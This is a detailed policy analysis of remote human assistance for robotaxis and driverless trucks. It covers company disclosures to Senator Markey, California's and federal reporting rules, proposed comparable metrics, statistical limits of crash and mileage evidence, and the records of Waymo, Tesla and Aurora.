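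Other facts came out only when somebody asked. When Senator Markey questioned Waymo's chief safety officer at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, the officer said that some of the company's assistants worked overseas (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). About two weeks later, Waymo's letter stated how many assistants were on duty.

How often these workers help is still unknown. Markey asked for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and for the proportion of those sessions that changed what the vehicle was going to do. None of the seven companies gave either figure.

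| Company | Reply about frequency | Reason for giving no figure |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | It changes continually | No standard measure exists; confidential business information |
| Motional | No rate, only the share of sessions about static obstacles | None |
| Nuro | None | Security, privacy and proprietary information |
| Tesla | Skips the question | Trade secrets, in general terms |
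| Waymo | Requests per mile are falling | Trade secrets; the raw number is "not material" |
| Zoox | None | None |

Markey's staff write that every company "refused" to disclose how often remote workers help its vehicles. That word fits Waymo and May Mobility, but Motional and Zoox only omitted the figure. The staff also argue that if workers help often, the companies' claims about autonomy are weaker than they sound. The missing figures don't show that help is frequent, because a company could have reasons to withhold the number whether its cars needed help often or rarely.

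### The reasons for keeping quiet

Waymo makes the fullest case for trade secrecy, writing that the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and plans for growth. The argument has some merit, since a rival that knew how many interventions Waymo's cars needed per mile could estimate what Waymo spends on remote staff. But that rate would not reveal how the software works. Waymo also lists "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential, which is odd because the same letter gives the size of its fleet and the number of assistants on duty, from which a reader can estimate such a ratio.

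Cruise's experience in 2023 suggests that companies may also withhold information about remote help to avoid bad press. Its chief executive was fairly frank about remote help and the company got alarming headlines, while companies that had said nothing got none. If only one company publishes its figures, readers may compare them with an ideal of zero. If every company had to publish, readers could compare it with its competitors instead. A legal requirement might therefore harm a company's reputation less than voluntary disclosure would.

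Trade secrecy is a better argument against publishing a figure than against giving it to a regulator. Waymo objected to putting the data in a letter that might become public without legal protection, and Aurora and Tesla offered to discuss sensitive matters privately. A regulator could collect detailed records in confidence and publish only totals.

May Mobility objects that companies measure remote help differently, so their numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". This is correct. Aurora's percentages, for example, can't be readily compared with PlusAI's. It is also a good reason for a standard definition, which the companies could have asked for. May Mobility adds that its rate changes quickly as the technology improves, but a series of dated figures would show those changes.

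Waymo reasonably claims that the raw number of requests reveals little about performance, but that doesn't justify withholding the share of sessions that changed the car's plan. The claim also weakens Waymo's appeal to trade secrecy, because if the number isn't material to understanding the system's performance, it is hard to see how it could give competitors "deep insights" into Waymo's engineering progress. Waymo could answer that only the breakdown of requests is revealing, but the public would need that same breakdown to understand the system's performance.

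Nuro worries that disclosing details could create security vulnerabilities. An attacker would learn very little from an average rate per mile. Knowing when an operations centre is short of staff would be more useful, but nobody needs that information to compare companies.

The refusals are harder to defend where they concern particular incidents. Markey asked about every crash, disengagement or near miss that involved remote assistance. Motional replied that it had had no such crash or near miss. Waymo declined to answer, again citing confidentiality. Five weeks before Waymo sent its letter, one of its cars had passed the school bus in Austin because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The public got its account of the mistake from federal investigators two weeks after the letter, though Waymo might argue that the incident was neither a crash nor a near miss.

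### Disengagements in California

From 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements every year, and for more than a decade these reports provided the main public statistics on automated driving. Claims Journal (2020) called them the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States, though the companies questioned their value.

The legal definition appears in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. A disengagement was a deactivation of "autonomous mode" in one of these circumstances:

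- The technology had failed.
- Safe operation required the test driver to take manual control immediately.
- In a driverless vehicle, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology.

Ordinary remote assistance meets none of these conditions because it leaves autonomous mode on. The California Code of Regulations' *Section 227.02* (2024) defined a vehicle as being in that mode when hardware and software perform the driving task, whether or not a person is supervising. When a remote assistant draws a path around a delivery van, the car still steers and brakes itself. If a safety driver takes the wheel to get around the same van, the company has to decide whether safety required the takeover. A driverless test car could therefore have received remote advice at every junction for a year without a reportable disengagement.

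The reports also left out commercial service. California issues separate permits for testing and for *deployment*, the stage at which a company can offer its vehicles to the public commercially, and only testing permits required companies to report disengagements. In the year to November 2025, all the companies drove a little over nine million test miles in the state. Waymo gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone. At the 6.3 miles per trip in its earlier state reports, that month of paid service comes to about 9.6 million miles, roughly the distance the whole industry reported for a year of testing.

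### Why the 2025 results do not rank the companies

According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that used the DMV's data, Nuro recorded 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles. Waymo reported 3,346,708 test miles and Zoox 1,213,646. Waymo reportedly averaged one disengagement in nearly 20,000 miles, and Zoox one in about 60,000.

The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Ranking companies by these figures would make Zoox three times as good as Waymo and more than 90 times as good as Nuro. Zoox's rate is imprecise because it implies only about 20 disengagements, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain gaps this large, so it is not the main problem with the ranking.

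Companies apply the definition of a disengagement differently. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. The Robot Report likewise complained that in the 2023 data each company decides for itself what to count. Even the California DMV has described the rule in two ways. The legal text covered failures and safety-related takeovers, but the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the new regulations, says the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Even with identical vehicles, a company that followed the broader reading would have reported more disengagements than one that followed the narrower reading.

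The companies also test different things. Waymo's most familiar driving takes place under its deployment permit and is not included in the reports, so its test miles probably contain a larger share of new roads, vehicles and software. Waymo's history supports this explanation. Robohub puts Waymo's 2018 figure at about 11,000 miles per disengagement, up from 5,600 the year before. If the 2025 figure was nearly 20,000, it had less than doubled in seven years, while Waymo built a driverless service that gave more than a million rides a month in California. A statistic that rose so little over that period cannot be a good measure of how well Waymo's cars drive.

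Even a single company's trend is hard to interpret. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, a drop too large to be due to chance. Consumer Watchdog took it as a bad sign for Nuro's planned robotaxi service with Uber and Lucid. That may be right, but a new type of vehicle, busier streets or more cautious safety drivers could also explain the drop.

### What California now requires

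On 28 April 2026, California adopted new regulations that abolish disengagement reports. The DMV concluded that they had not provided meaningful safety insights. The industry had also lobbied against them, arguing that other measures had a closer connection to safety. Companies must now report the following instead:

| Event or figure | When it is reportable | Kind of permit |
|---|---|---|
| Miles travelled | Always | Testing and deployment |
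| Crashes | In the same form as federal crash reports | Testing and deployment |
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
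| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, under strong braking, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |

The rules also let police issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass that notice on to the DMV.

The greatest improvement is that commercial miles now count. But none of the new measures counts remote assistance. A company must report an immobilisation if a remote driver takes one minute to move a stuck car out of a traffic lane, but not if an assistant spends 20 minutes drawing paths for the same car, because the car then continues under its own control. The definition therefore makes a company that uses remote driving look worse, even if it clears the road sooner.

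The definition would have excluded most of Waymo's long stops on the day of the San Francisco power cut. By Waymo's count, someone had to move the car in about 4% of them, so at most that share would have been immobilisations under the new rule. For each immobilisation, companies must record how long the vehicle was stopped, what they tried before someone moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. The other 96% of stops could have gone unreported, though many of those cars had been waiting for a remote assistant.

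The new category of system failure may also exclude some events that used to count as disengagements. Suppose a safety driver brakes because the software has not recognised a closed lane. The old definition counted this as a disengagement if safety required the driver to step in. Under the new one, a company could argue that the software made a poor decision but did not malfunction. The new definition does include cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", so much will depend on how the DMV applies it.

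The DMV's draft rules would have required more information about remote staff than the final rules do. The DMV had also proposed a state permit for every remote assistant. Companies objected that assistants do not perform the driving task, and the DMV agreed, adding that permits would be a burden in a job with frequent turnover. It also dropped a requirement to report the number, location and response times of staff who retrieve stopped vehicles. Remote drivers still need permits. Assistants need training and a driving licence, and the DMV told the Assembly's staff that a foreign licence is valid, so Waymo's centres in the Philippines can continue.

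Some of the rules took effect immediately, and others were due to follow over several months, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A full year of the new data cannot exist before spring 2027.

Robotaxi companies also report to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The new rules leave its requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which summarises Waymo's filings, shows that the company fulfilled 95.5% of the 3.9 million trips customers requested in the last quarter of 2025, with 7.1 collisions and 13 complaints per 100,000 trips. Many of the entries on severe injuries are redacted, and Californians cannot look up how often Waymo's cars need human help.

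### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems under its Standing General Order. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year to June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's paper. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so calculating a crash rate from this total requires mileage figures from another source.

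These reports are currently the only national record that can show whether a remote worker was involved, but they are unreliable on this point because companies have used the form's code for remote operators inconsistently.

The written description of a crash can be more useful. Zoox told Markey that its descriptions would mention any part its remote staff played. Waymo and Zoox say they do not ask NHTSA to keep these descriptions confidential, but Tesla withheld its own until May 2026. When a company redacts the description, outsiders have only the code.

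The order also covers only crashes. The Waymo that passed the school bus in Austin hit nobody, so the crash data would not reveal the assistant's mistake. Nor would it show a car that blocks a street for half an hour while waiting for an answer. In June 2026, when two senators asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) complained that companies have to report little safety data to the agency.

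### Proposals in Congress

When Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026, he said he would soon introduce a bill on remote operators. The bill would set standards for network delay and for the operators' location and qualifications, and require companies to report on their use of remote operators. He also asked NHTSA to investigate. By early December there was no clear sign that he had introduced the bill.

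That promise is separate from the AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced on 29 January, before his investigation began. The bill would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Companies would report monthly, and NHTSA would publish the data in machine-readable form (Congress.wiki, 2026). The bill had made no progress by June. Its count of unplanned stoppages could capture some of the waiting that California's definition misses, but not requests for help that a worker answers quickly.

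Other bills deal with parts of the problem. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards for keeping driverless vehicles from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill, would create federal rules for driverless trucks. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reports that it would require the trucks' remote assistants and remote drivers to work in the United States or its territories. This requirement would not affect Waymo's overseas staff, who assist robotaxis. CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* says the Act would also bring the trucks' crash reporting into line with NHTSA's.

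The SELF DRIVE bill could reduce the information that states collect themselves. It would replace NHTSA's order with a national data repository open to state and local transport agencies, but those agencies could no longer demand crash reports that the repository already covers, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. California wrote its new rules so that crash reporting would continue even if the federal order ended, but the bill might override that safeguard. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027.

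### Germany, the UK and China

Germany regulates the human role more directly. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the system off and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle's keeper must store the number and times of those approvals, and the federal motor transport authority can demand the data. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys with nobody in charge on board, but leaves most of the details to later regulations. The 2023 guidelines from China's transport ministry set a minimum number of remote safety operators for a fleet of driverless taxis.

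A minimum staffing level ensures that someone is available, but it does not reveal how often the cars need help. The German rule is the more useful precedent because it shows that a legislature can define a type of remote help precisely enough to make companies count it, although it does not make them publish anything.

### A minimum set of comparable figures

Six numbers would be enough for a basic comparison between companies. Each company would report them separately for city streets and freeways, because otherwise a shift towards easier roads can look like progress.

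| Figure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Driverless miles | All miles with nobody in the driver's seat, with or without passengers |
| Requests | Every call for help that a vehicle sends |
| Answered requests | Requests that a worker answers before the system resolves them |
| Interventions | Answers, unrequested commands and remote drives that change what the vehicle does |
| Blocking stops | Stops of two minutes or more in a traffic lane, except in ordinary queues, however they end |
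| Crashes and traffic violations | All of them, marked to show whether the vehicle had sent a request and whether a worker had given any input |

Leaving out any of the three counts of remote help could reverse a comparison. Here are two invented fleets that each drive 50,000 miles on similar city streets:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 300 |
| Answered requests | 200 | 280 |
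| Interventions | 140 | 250 |
| Violations with no request | 1 | 6 |

Fleet B's cars request help less than a third as often as Fleet A's, but humans intervene in Fleet B nearly twice as often. The two measures differ because Fleet A's cars usually send requests as a precaution and then resolve the situation without help. Fleet B also had six violations with no request, which suggests that its cars sometimes fail to request help when they should.

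Most of the raw data already exists. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, and Tesla logs all remote actions. Interventions would be the hardest to count consistently, because someone has to determine what the vehicle would have done without help. Motional's vehicles send a proposed plan with each request, so software could compare that plan with what the vehicle did after receiving the answer. When a vehicle waits for permission, as Waymo's cars did at dead traffic lights, even a "yes" should count as an intervention.

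Companies could still interpret these definitions somewhat in their own favour, so an outside auditor should check a sample of the logs. TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance shows that a company can give an outsider that kind of access. Publishing quarterly totals three months late would reduce their value to competitors. A small fleet might need years to record enough crashes for a meaningful comparison, but it could produce useful counts of requests and interventions within a few weeks.

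## What would show readiness for unsupervised operation

Even a company that published all six figures would still have to argue from them that its vehicles were ready, and "ready" can mean at least three things:

- *Safe with help*: the vehicle is safe while remote workers are available.
- *Safe without help*: the vehicle stays safe when help comes late or never comes.
- *Self-sufficient*: the vehicle needs no help.

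An unsupervised vehicle must be safe without human help, but it can still ask for help. A car that asks a remote worker about a double-parked van can be unsupervised, because nobody has to watch it while it waits for an answer. If a slow answer could cause a crash, somebody has to be ready to prevent one, and the car is supervised regardless of that person's job title.

### From 99% to "nearly ready"

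People often go straight from a high autonomous share of miles to the conclusion that a vehicle is almost ready. Written out in full, the argument needs several premises:

1. The vehicle drove 99% of its miles without human help.
2. It drove those miles safely.
3. Its future miles will be like the miles in the sample.
4. On the other 1%, nothing dangerous would have happened without help.
5. The gap is small, so closing it will take little work.
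6. Therefore the vehicle is nearly ready to run unsupervised.

Premise 1 may well be true under the company's definition of help. Premise 2 does not follow from it, because a vehicle that misreads a scene and keeps driving is also driving without help. Premise 3 is reasonable for a truck that stays on one highway route, but much weaker for a robotaxi service about to open in a snowy city.

Premise 5 has a poor track record, since thirty years passed between the 98% autonomous crossing of the United States in 1995 and the first crossing with no interventions. The remaining work depends on how many kinds of situation the software still cannot handle, and the last 1% of miles contains the situations engineers have found hardest.

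Premise 4 matters most for safety, and the percentage doesn't measure it. Suppose two fleets each get help once every 100 miles, for one mile at a time, so both score 99%. In the first fleet, every vehicle would have stopped safely without help. In the second, one in every hundred cases where a vehicle got help would otherwise have ended in a crash, or one crash every 10,000 miles. The first fleet may be ready to run unsupervised, although it would strand many passengers, while the second is far from ready. A fleet that scored only 95% but always stopped safely would be closer to ready than the second fleet.

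### What would have happened without the help

A company can test premise 4 *counterfactually*, by going through its interventions and asking what each vehicle would have done if nobody had stepped in.

If the vehicle would have carried on safely without remote help, the help was unnecessary. If it would have stopped safely, the company would have lost a trip and perhaps paid for a technician to drive out. A collision would have been a safety failure. A stop in a live traffic lane is between a safe stop and a collision in severity, because it may hold up an ambulance or cause another driver to crash.

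The test can also show that help did harm. If the remote worker had not answered, the Waymo car in Austin would presumably have stayed stopped for the school bus, so the answer caused the violation.

Waymo has applied the test to its safety drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes how the company replayed each disengagement from 2019 in simulation:

1. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the safety driver took over, along with what its sensors recorded.
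2. The same version of the software that was on the car then drives the simulated car for the next few seconds.
3. The simulator checks whether the car's new path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else.
4. If it does, a model of human behaviour replaces the other person's recorded movements, since that person might have braked or swerved.
5. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates how severe the impact would have been.

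The fourth step is necessary because people react to what a car does. In Waymo's example, a car slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the car, and the car behind appears to run into it, but only because the driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording.

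Over 6.1 million miles, the cars had 20 real contacts with other road users or objects. In simulation, there would have been another 27 if the safety drivers had not taken over, and two of the real ones would have been worse. By this estimate, removing the safety drivers in 2019 would have more than doubled the number of contacts. None of the real or simulated contacts would be expected to cause severe injuries, although five of the simulated ones would probably have set off an airbag.

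In simulated replays, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. Since 29 did lead to contact, there must have been at least 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. That total includes every switch to manual driving, even routine ones. Predicted contacts were at least a thousand times rarer, at about one every 210,000 miles, so a count of interventions is a poor guide to danger.

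The replay can be wrong because Waymo's model gives one fixed response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary, so a near miss in the simulation might have been a crash on the road. The sensor recordings also come from the path the car actually took, and they fit the simulated path less well the further the two diverge. Waymo checks parts of the simulation against reality. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes hard-braking tests on a closed course to check whether the simulated car brakes like the real one. Waymo also states there that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to judge readiness.

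The simulation's short time span is probably its biggest limitation for studying remote help. A few seconds are enough to show whether a car would have hit the vehicle in front, but a car whose request goes unanswered may sit in a lane for twenty minutes, and the simulation cannot show what the traffic around it would do. A company could test this directly by withholding answers to a random sample of requests while safety drivers are on board. It could then record where each car stopped, for how long, and whether the safety driver had to step in.

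### How many miles it takes

Crashes are rare, so a vehicle can drive a long way without one and still be dangerous. If a vehicle fails r times per mile on average, and failures are independent, the chance of no failure in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that r is below about 3/n.

In 2016, the research organisation RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

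Less serious crashes are more frequent, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. The first two human rates below are benchmarks Waymo uses for ordinary streets in the cities it serves, and the third is RAND's national figure.

| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without a single one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
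| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

At the end of 2023, when Aurora reported that 99% of its miles needed no on-site support, it was driving about 25,000 miles a week. At that pace, Aurora would have needed 32 weeks without an injury to match the first row, 11 years to match the second and more than 200 years to match the third. The 1995 crossing covered 2,849 miles. Even with no failures, that distance would only have ruled out failure rates above about one every 950 miles.

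An autonomy percentage, by contrast, can be measured with very little driving. If a truck fleet gets help for one mile in every hundred, 25,000 miles will include about 250 miles with help, enough to estimate the share driven without help as 99%, to within about a tenth of a percentage point. One week of driving can therefore give a precise percentage but almost no information about serious crashes.

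The formula also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. A company that changes its software every few weeks never drives 275 million miles with one version, so it has to argue that each new version is at least as safe as the last. This is one reason developers rely on simulation as well as mileage.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the only operator with enough driverless miles for researchers to learn much about injuries. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles.

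Waymo counts its own cars' crashes using the reports it has to file with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense areas. It also raises the human injury rate because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Crashes count no matter who was at fault.

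| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Three is a small number, but the gap is too large to be due to luck. Even if Waymo had been lucky and its true average over that distance was nine crashes, its rate would still be about 85% below the benchmark.

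Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report on fatal crashes separately, although its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles. Based on the counts in the crash study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers on comparable streets would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. So Waymo would need to have been in none or one to show convincingly that its rate was lower.

The best independent check comes from Teoh and two colleagues, who work for an institute funded by insurers. They avoided the problem of unreported crashes in a different way, by reading the descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 crashes that met this test, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles at a 91% lower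 rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

The two analyses differ widely on San Francisco, where Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes and Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable ones. Much of the gap comes from their estimates of the human crash rate. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues arrived at 1.27. They included Oakland and other surrounding areas, which are probably easier to drive in, and didn't correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark seems to better match the streets its cars use, but the result depends heavily on which benchmark is chosen, since they differ fivefold. Across all cities, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49. The Waymo cars' rate of 0.67 would be 55% below that, even though it includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues would have left out.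 There is therefore little doubt that Waymo's cars have an advantage, though its size is uncertain.

Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a car as safe as a careful person. They also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo has a good reply, which is that its results for airbags, which go off whether or not anyone is in the car, are about as good as its results for injuries. A study of insurance claims by Swiss Re and Waymo addresses another possible objection, that Waymo's cars are simply newer. It found that over 25 million miles, the cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models.

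None of this evidence applies to other companies or to freeways. It also provides little information about violations that happen not to hurt anyone, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

### What the record shows about driving without help

Waymo drove all of these miles with remote assistants on duty, so the crash rate reflects the cars and the assistants working together, including the effect of any crashes that the assistants' answers prevented or caused. The record is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safe with help, at least on city streets.

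The low crash rate is also some evidence that the cars are safe without help. Based on staffing figures from February 2026, a remote assistant could be connected to a car for only about 4% of its driving time. Cars that needed continuous supervision could not have achieved such a low crash rate with nobody watching for the other 96%.

The doubt is about the moments when the cars get help. Suppose people intervene once every 100 miles (an invented rate). That makes 2.7 million interventions over 271.3 million miles. If one in 3,200 of them prevented an injury crash, then without them the cars would have injured people as often as human drivers do. So Waymo needs to show more than that nearly all of its remote help is trivial. Even if 99.9% of the interventions made no difference to safety, about 2,700 would have made one.

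The real proportion is probably much smaller, because the cars usually stop before they receive help, and a stopped car that gets no answer mostly stays where it is. But Waymo has not published a replay of its remote interventions like the one it made for its safety drivers, and the crash record cannot substitute for one.

The crash record is very weak evidence that the cars are self-sufficient, because a fleet that needed remote help at every junction could still have an excellent crash rate.

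### Safety cases and their scores

A new operator cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles before its first driverless trip, so most leading developers instead decide using a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases.

The main claim in Aurora's safety case is that its trucks are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five broad claims support it: that the trucks are proficient, fail-safe, resilient, continuously improving and trustworthy. Each of these is divided into smaller claims. Before anyone collects evidence for a claim, a team defines what would be enough to satisfy it. Other teams then gather test results, simulations and engineering documents, and specialists called Safety Case Leads close the claim if they decide this evidence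 meets the definition.

Aurora reports its progress as a percentage, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, which was 97% at the end of October 2024. Aurora launched driverless service six months later. PlusAI reported that its similar score, Safety Case Readiness, rose from 75% in the second half of 2024 to 86% in the first half of 2025. It requires 100% for its launch in 2027.

These scores measure how much of the documentation and testing for a safety case is complete, not the probability that the vehicle is safe or a share of miles. A score of 97% does not show which claims are still open. If a safety case had 100 equally weighted claims, the three still open could be about staff training records, or about whether the truck can stop after a brake failure. The last claims to close may also be the hardest, since teams can deal with the easy ones first. Aurora is right to treat any score below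 100% as a reason not to launch.

A company can close 100% of the claims on its list and still miss a hazard that nobody thought to include. Cruise's cars had a routine for pulling over after a crash, and a reviewer could have confirmed that it worked as designed without asking what would happen if someone was under the car. An outside reviewer might have asked, but in Aurora's process only Aurora employees judge the evidence and make the final decision.

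Simulations of past crashes also give only limited evidence of readiness. Aurora simulated fatal collisions from Interstate 45 in Texas, replacing the driver who started each one with its system, and found that none of the collisions would have occurred. This shows that the system does not repeat those drivers' fatal mistakes, but not what new mistakes it would make, since those would not appear in any record of human crashes. Aurora partly addresses this by simulating rare events far more often than trucks encounter them on the road, and by varying speeds, distances and lane positions to look for weaknesses.

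Still, a safety case, unlike mileage, can directly address whether the vehicle is safe without help. It can include a claim, supported by test results, that the vehicle reaches a safe stop when nobody answers its request for help. Aurora told Senator Markey that its trucks have to meet such a requirement. Publishing the safe-stop claim and its evidence would be far more informative than publishing the overall score.

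### How Tesla removed its monitors

In October 2025, Elon Musk expected Tesla to have no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin by the end of the year, according to *2025 q3 summary*, VectorShift's account of a call with investors. At the time, Tesla's cars in Austin had driven more than 250,000 miles with an empty driver's seat and a monitor elsewhere in the car. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026.

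Little is publicly known about what evidence Tesla required before it began removing the monitors. The 250,000 miles could not have been enough by themselves. Even with no injury crashes, they would only have ruled out rates above 12 per million miles, nearly four times Waymo's human benchmark for Austin. Tesla also had billions of miles from customers using its supervised system, but those customers could step in, so the miles would need a counterfactual test before they could count as evidence about empty cars. Tesla may have carried out such tests privately. It also removed the monitors gradually, which was more cautious than removing them all at once.

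In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the same formula, a clean record over that distance is compatible with nearly eight injury crashes per million miles. The miles may also have been fairly easy, since Tesla's service was often limited to outlying areas, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*.

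The word "notable" also seems to have excluded some crashes. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter by a critic of the company, Motorhead (2026) uses Tesla's reports to NHTSA to count 24 crashes of cars without a monitor through September. There were three a month from May to July, so at least six happened before the announcement. Another nine happened in August and six in September, including one that put somebody in hospital.

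For the cars without monitors, Motorhead's claim that crashes have grown faster than mileage looks wrong. These cars had driven a total of about 3.2 million kilometres (two million miles) by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). If they had driven about 450,000 miles by the end of July, their crash rate fell from roughly 20 per million miles to roughly 10. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the drop, but they don't support the claim of a rise.

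It is also too early to conclude that these cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Many of the crashes that companies report to NHTSA are minor ones that a human driver would never report to the police, so the total of 24 can't be compared well with a figure for human drivers. Injuries are easier to compare. Human drivers would have about three injury crashes over two million miles in Austin by the count of Teoh and colleagues, or six or seven by Waymo's benchmark. Motorhead mentions one for Tesla's cars without monitors. That is encouraging, but the record is so short that another bad month could change it considerably.

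Motorhead finds five crashes under remote driving since Tesla's service began, three of them after the monitors started to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before a remote worker took control and crashed it. Without help, those four cars would probably have stayed where they were. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox include no crash with a remote driver in control. Tesla's cars can therefore be safe with help only if its remote drivers are safe too, and a better automated driving system would not fix those drivers' mistakes.

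Since 3 September, Tesla has also carried passengers in the Cybercab. NHTSA said the next day that it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). The agency later sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards. Those standards mainly concern how a vehicle is built, so a satisfactory reply would not show that the software drives well. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the first two months. That count is hard to interpret without the Cybercab's mileage.

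NHTSA is reviewing a petition that claims Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The review covers a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles. If the claim is correct, the cars were breaking the law without requesting human help, and crash counts would not show it.

### Whether permanent help is acceptable

None of the leading companies promises a vehicle that never needs human help. PlusAI writes that remote assistance "will always be available if needed". Waymo says remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and is one reason it has been able to grow safely.

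Defenders of remote help can point to lifts, which have had emergency phones for decades without anyone considering them unfinished. A stuck lift holds its position by itself, and the phone lets passengers reach someone who can get them out. Asking for help can also be a sign of good engineering, since a car that detects when it can't handle a situation reliably is safer than one that proceeds anyway. And it may never be worth writing software for a situation that comes up once in a million miles if a person can resolve it in a few seconds.

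The opposing view is that remote workers hide how much the cars still can't do alone. Passengers see an empty driver's seat and assume the car can manage by itself, and investors see a growing fleet. The company has less reason to fix a weakness that remote workers can cover for. The weakness then becomes visible only when the workers are overwhelmed, as happened in San Francisco's power cut, and by then thousands of people may be depending on the cars.

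The lift analogy is persuasive only for vehicles that are safe without help. If a car waits safely where it is until someone answers, remote help mainly affects cost and convenience, and a company can reasonably keep it forever. If a late or wrong answer can injure someone, safety depends partly on the remote workers. The company then has to staff, test and audit their work accordingly, and its claim to run unsupervised is doubtful.

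The lift analogy also leaves out the effect on other people. A stuck lift inconveniences its passengers and whoever wanted to use it next, but a stuck robotaxi can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. In a fleet of a few hundred cars, the occasional car that stops in a lane and waits may cause little disruption, but at the same rate of stops per mile, a fleet of 20,000 would block streets every day, even if no car ever hit anyone. To be "safe without help", a car therefore has to stop somewhere harmless as well as avoid collisions.

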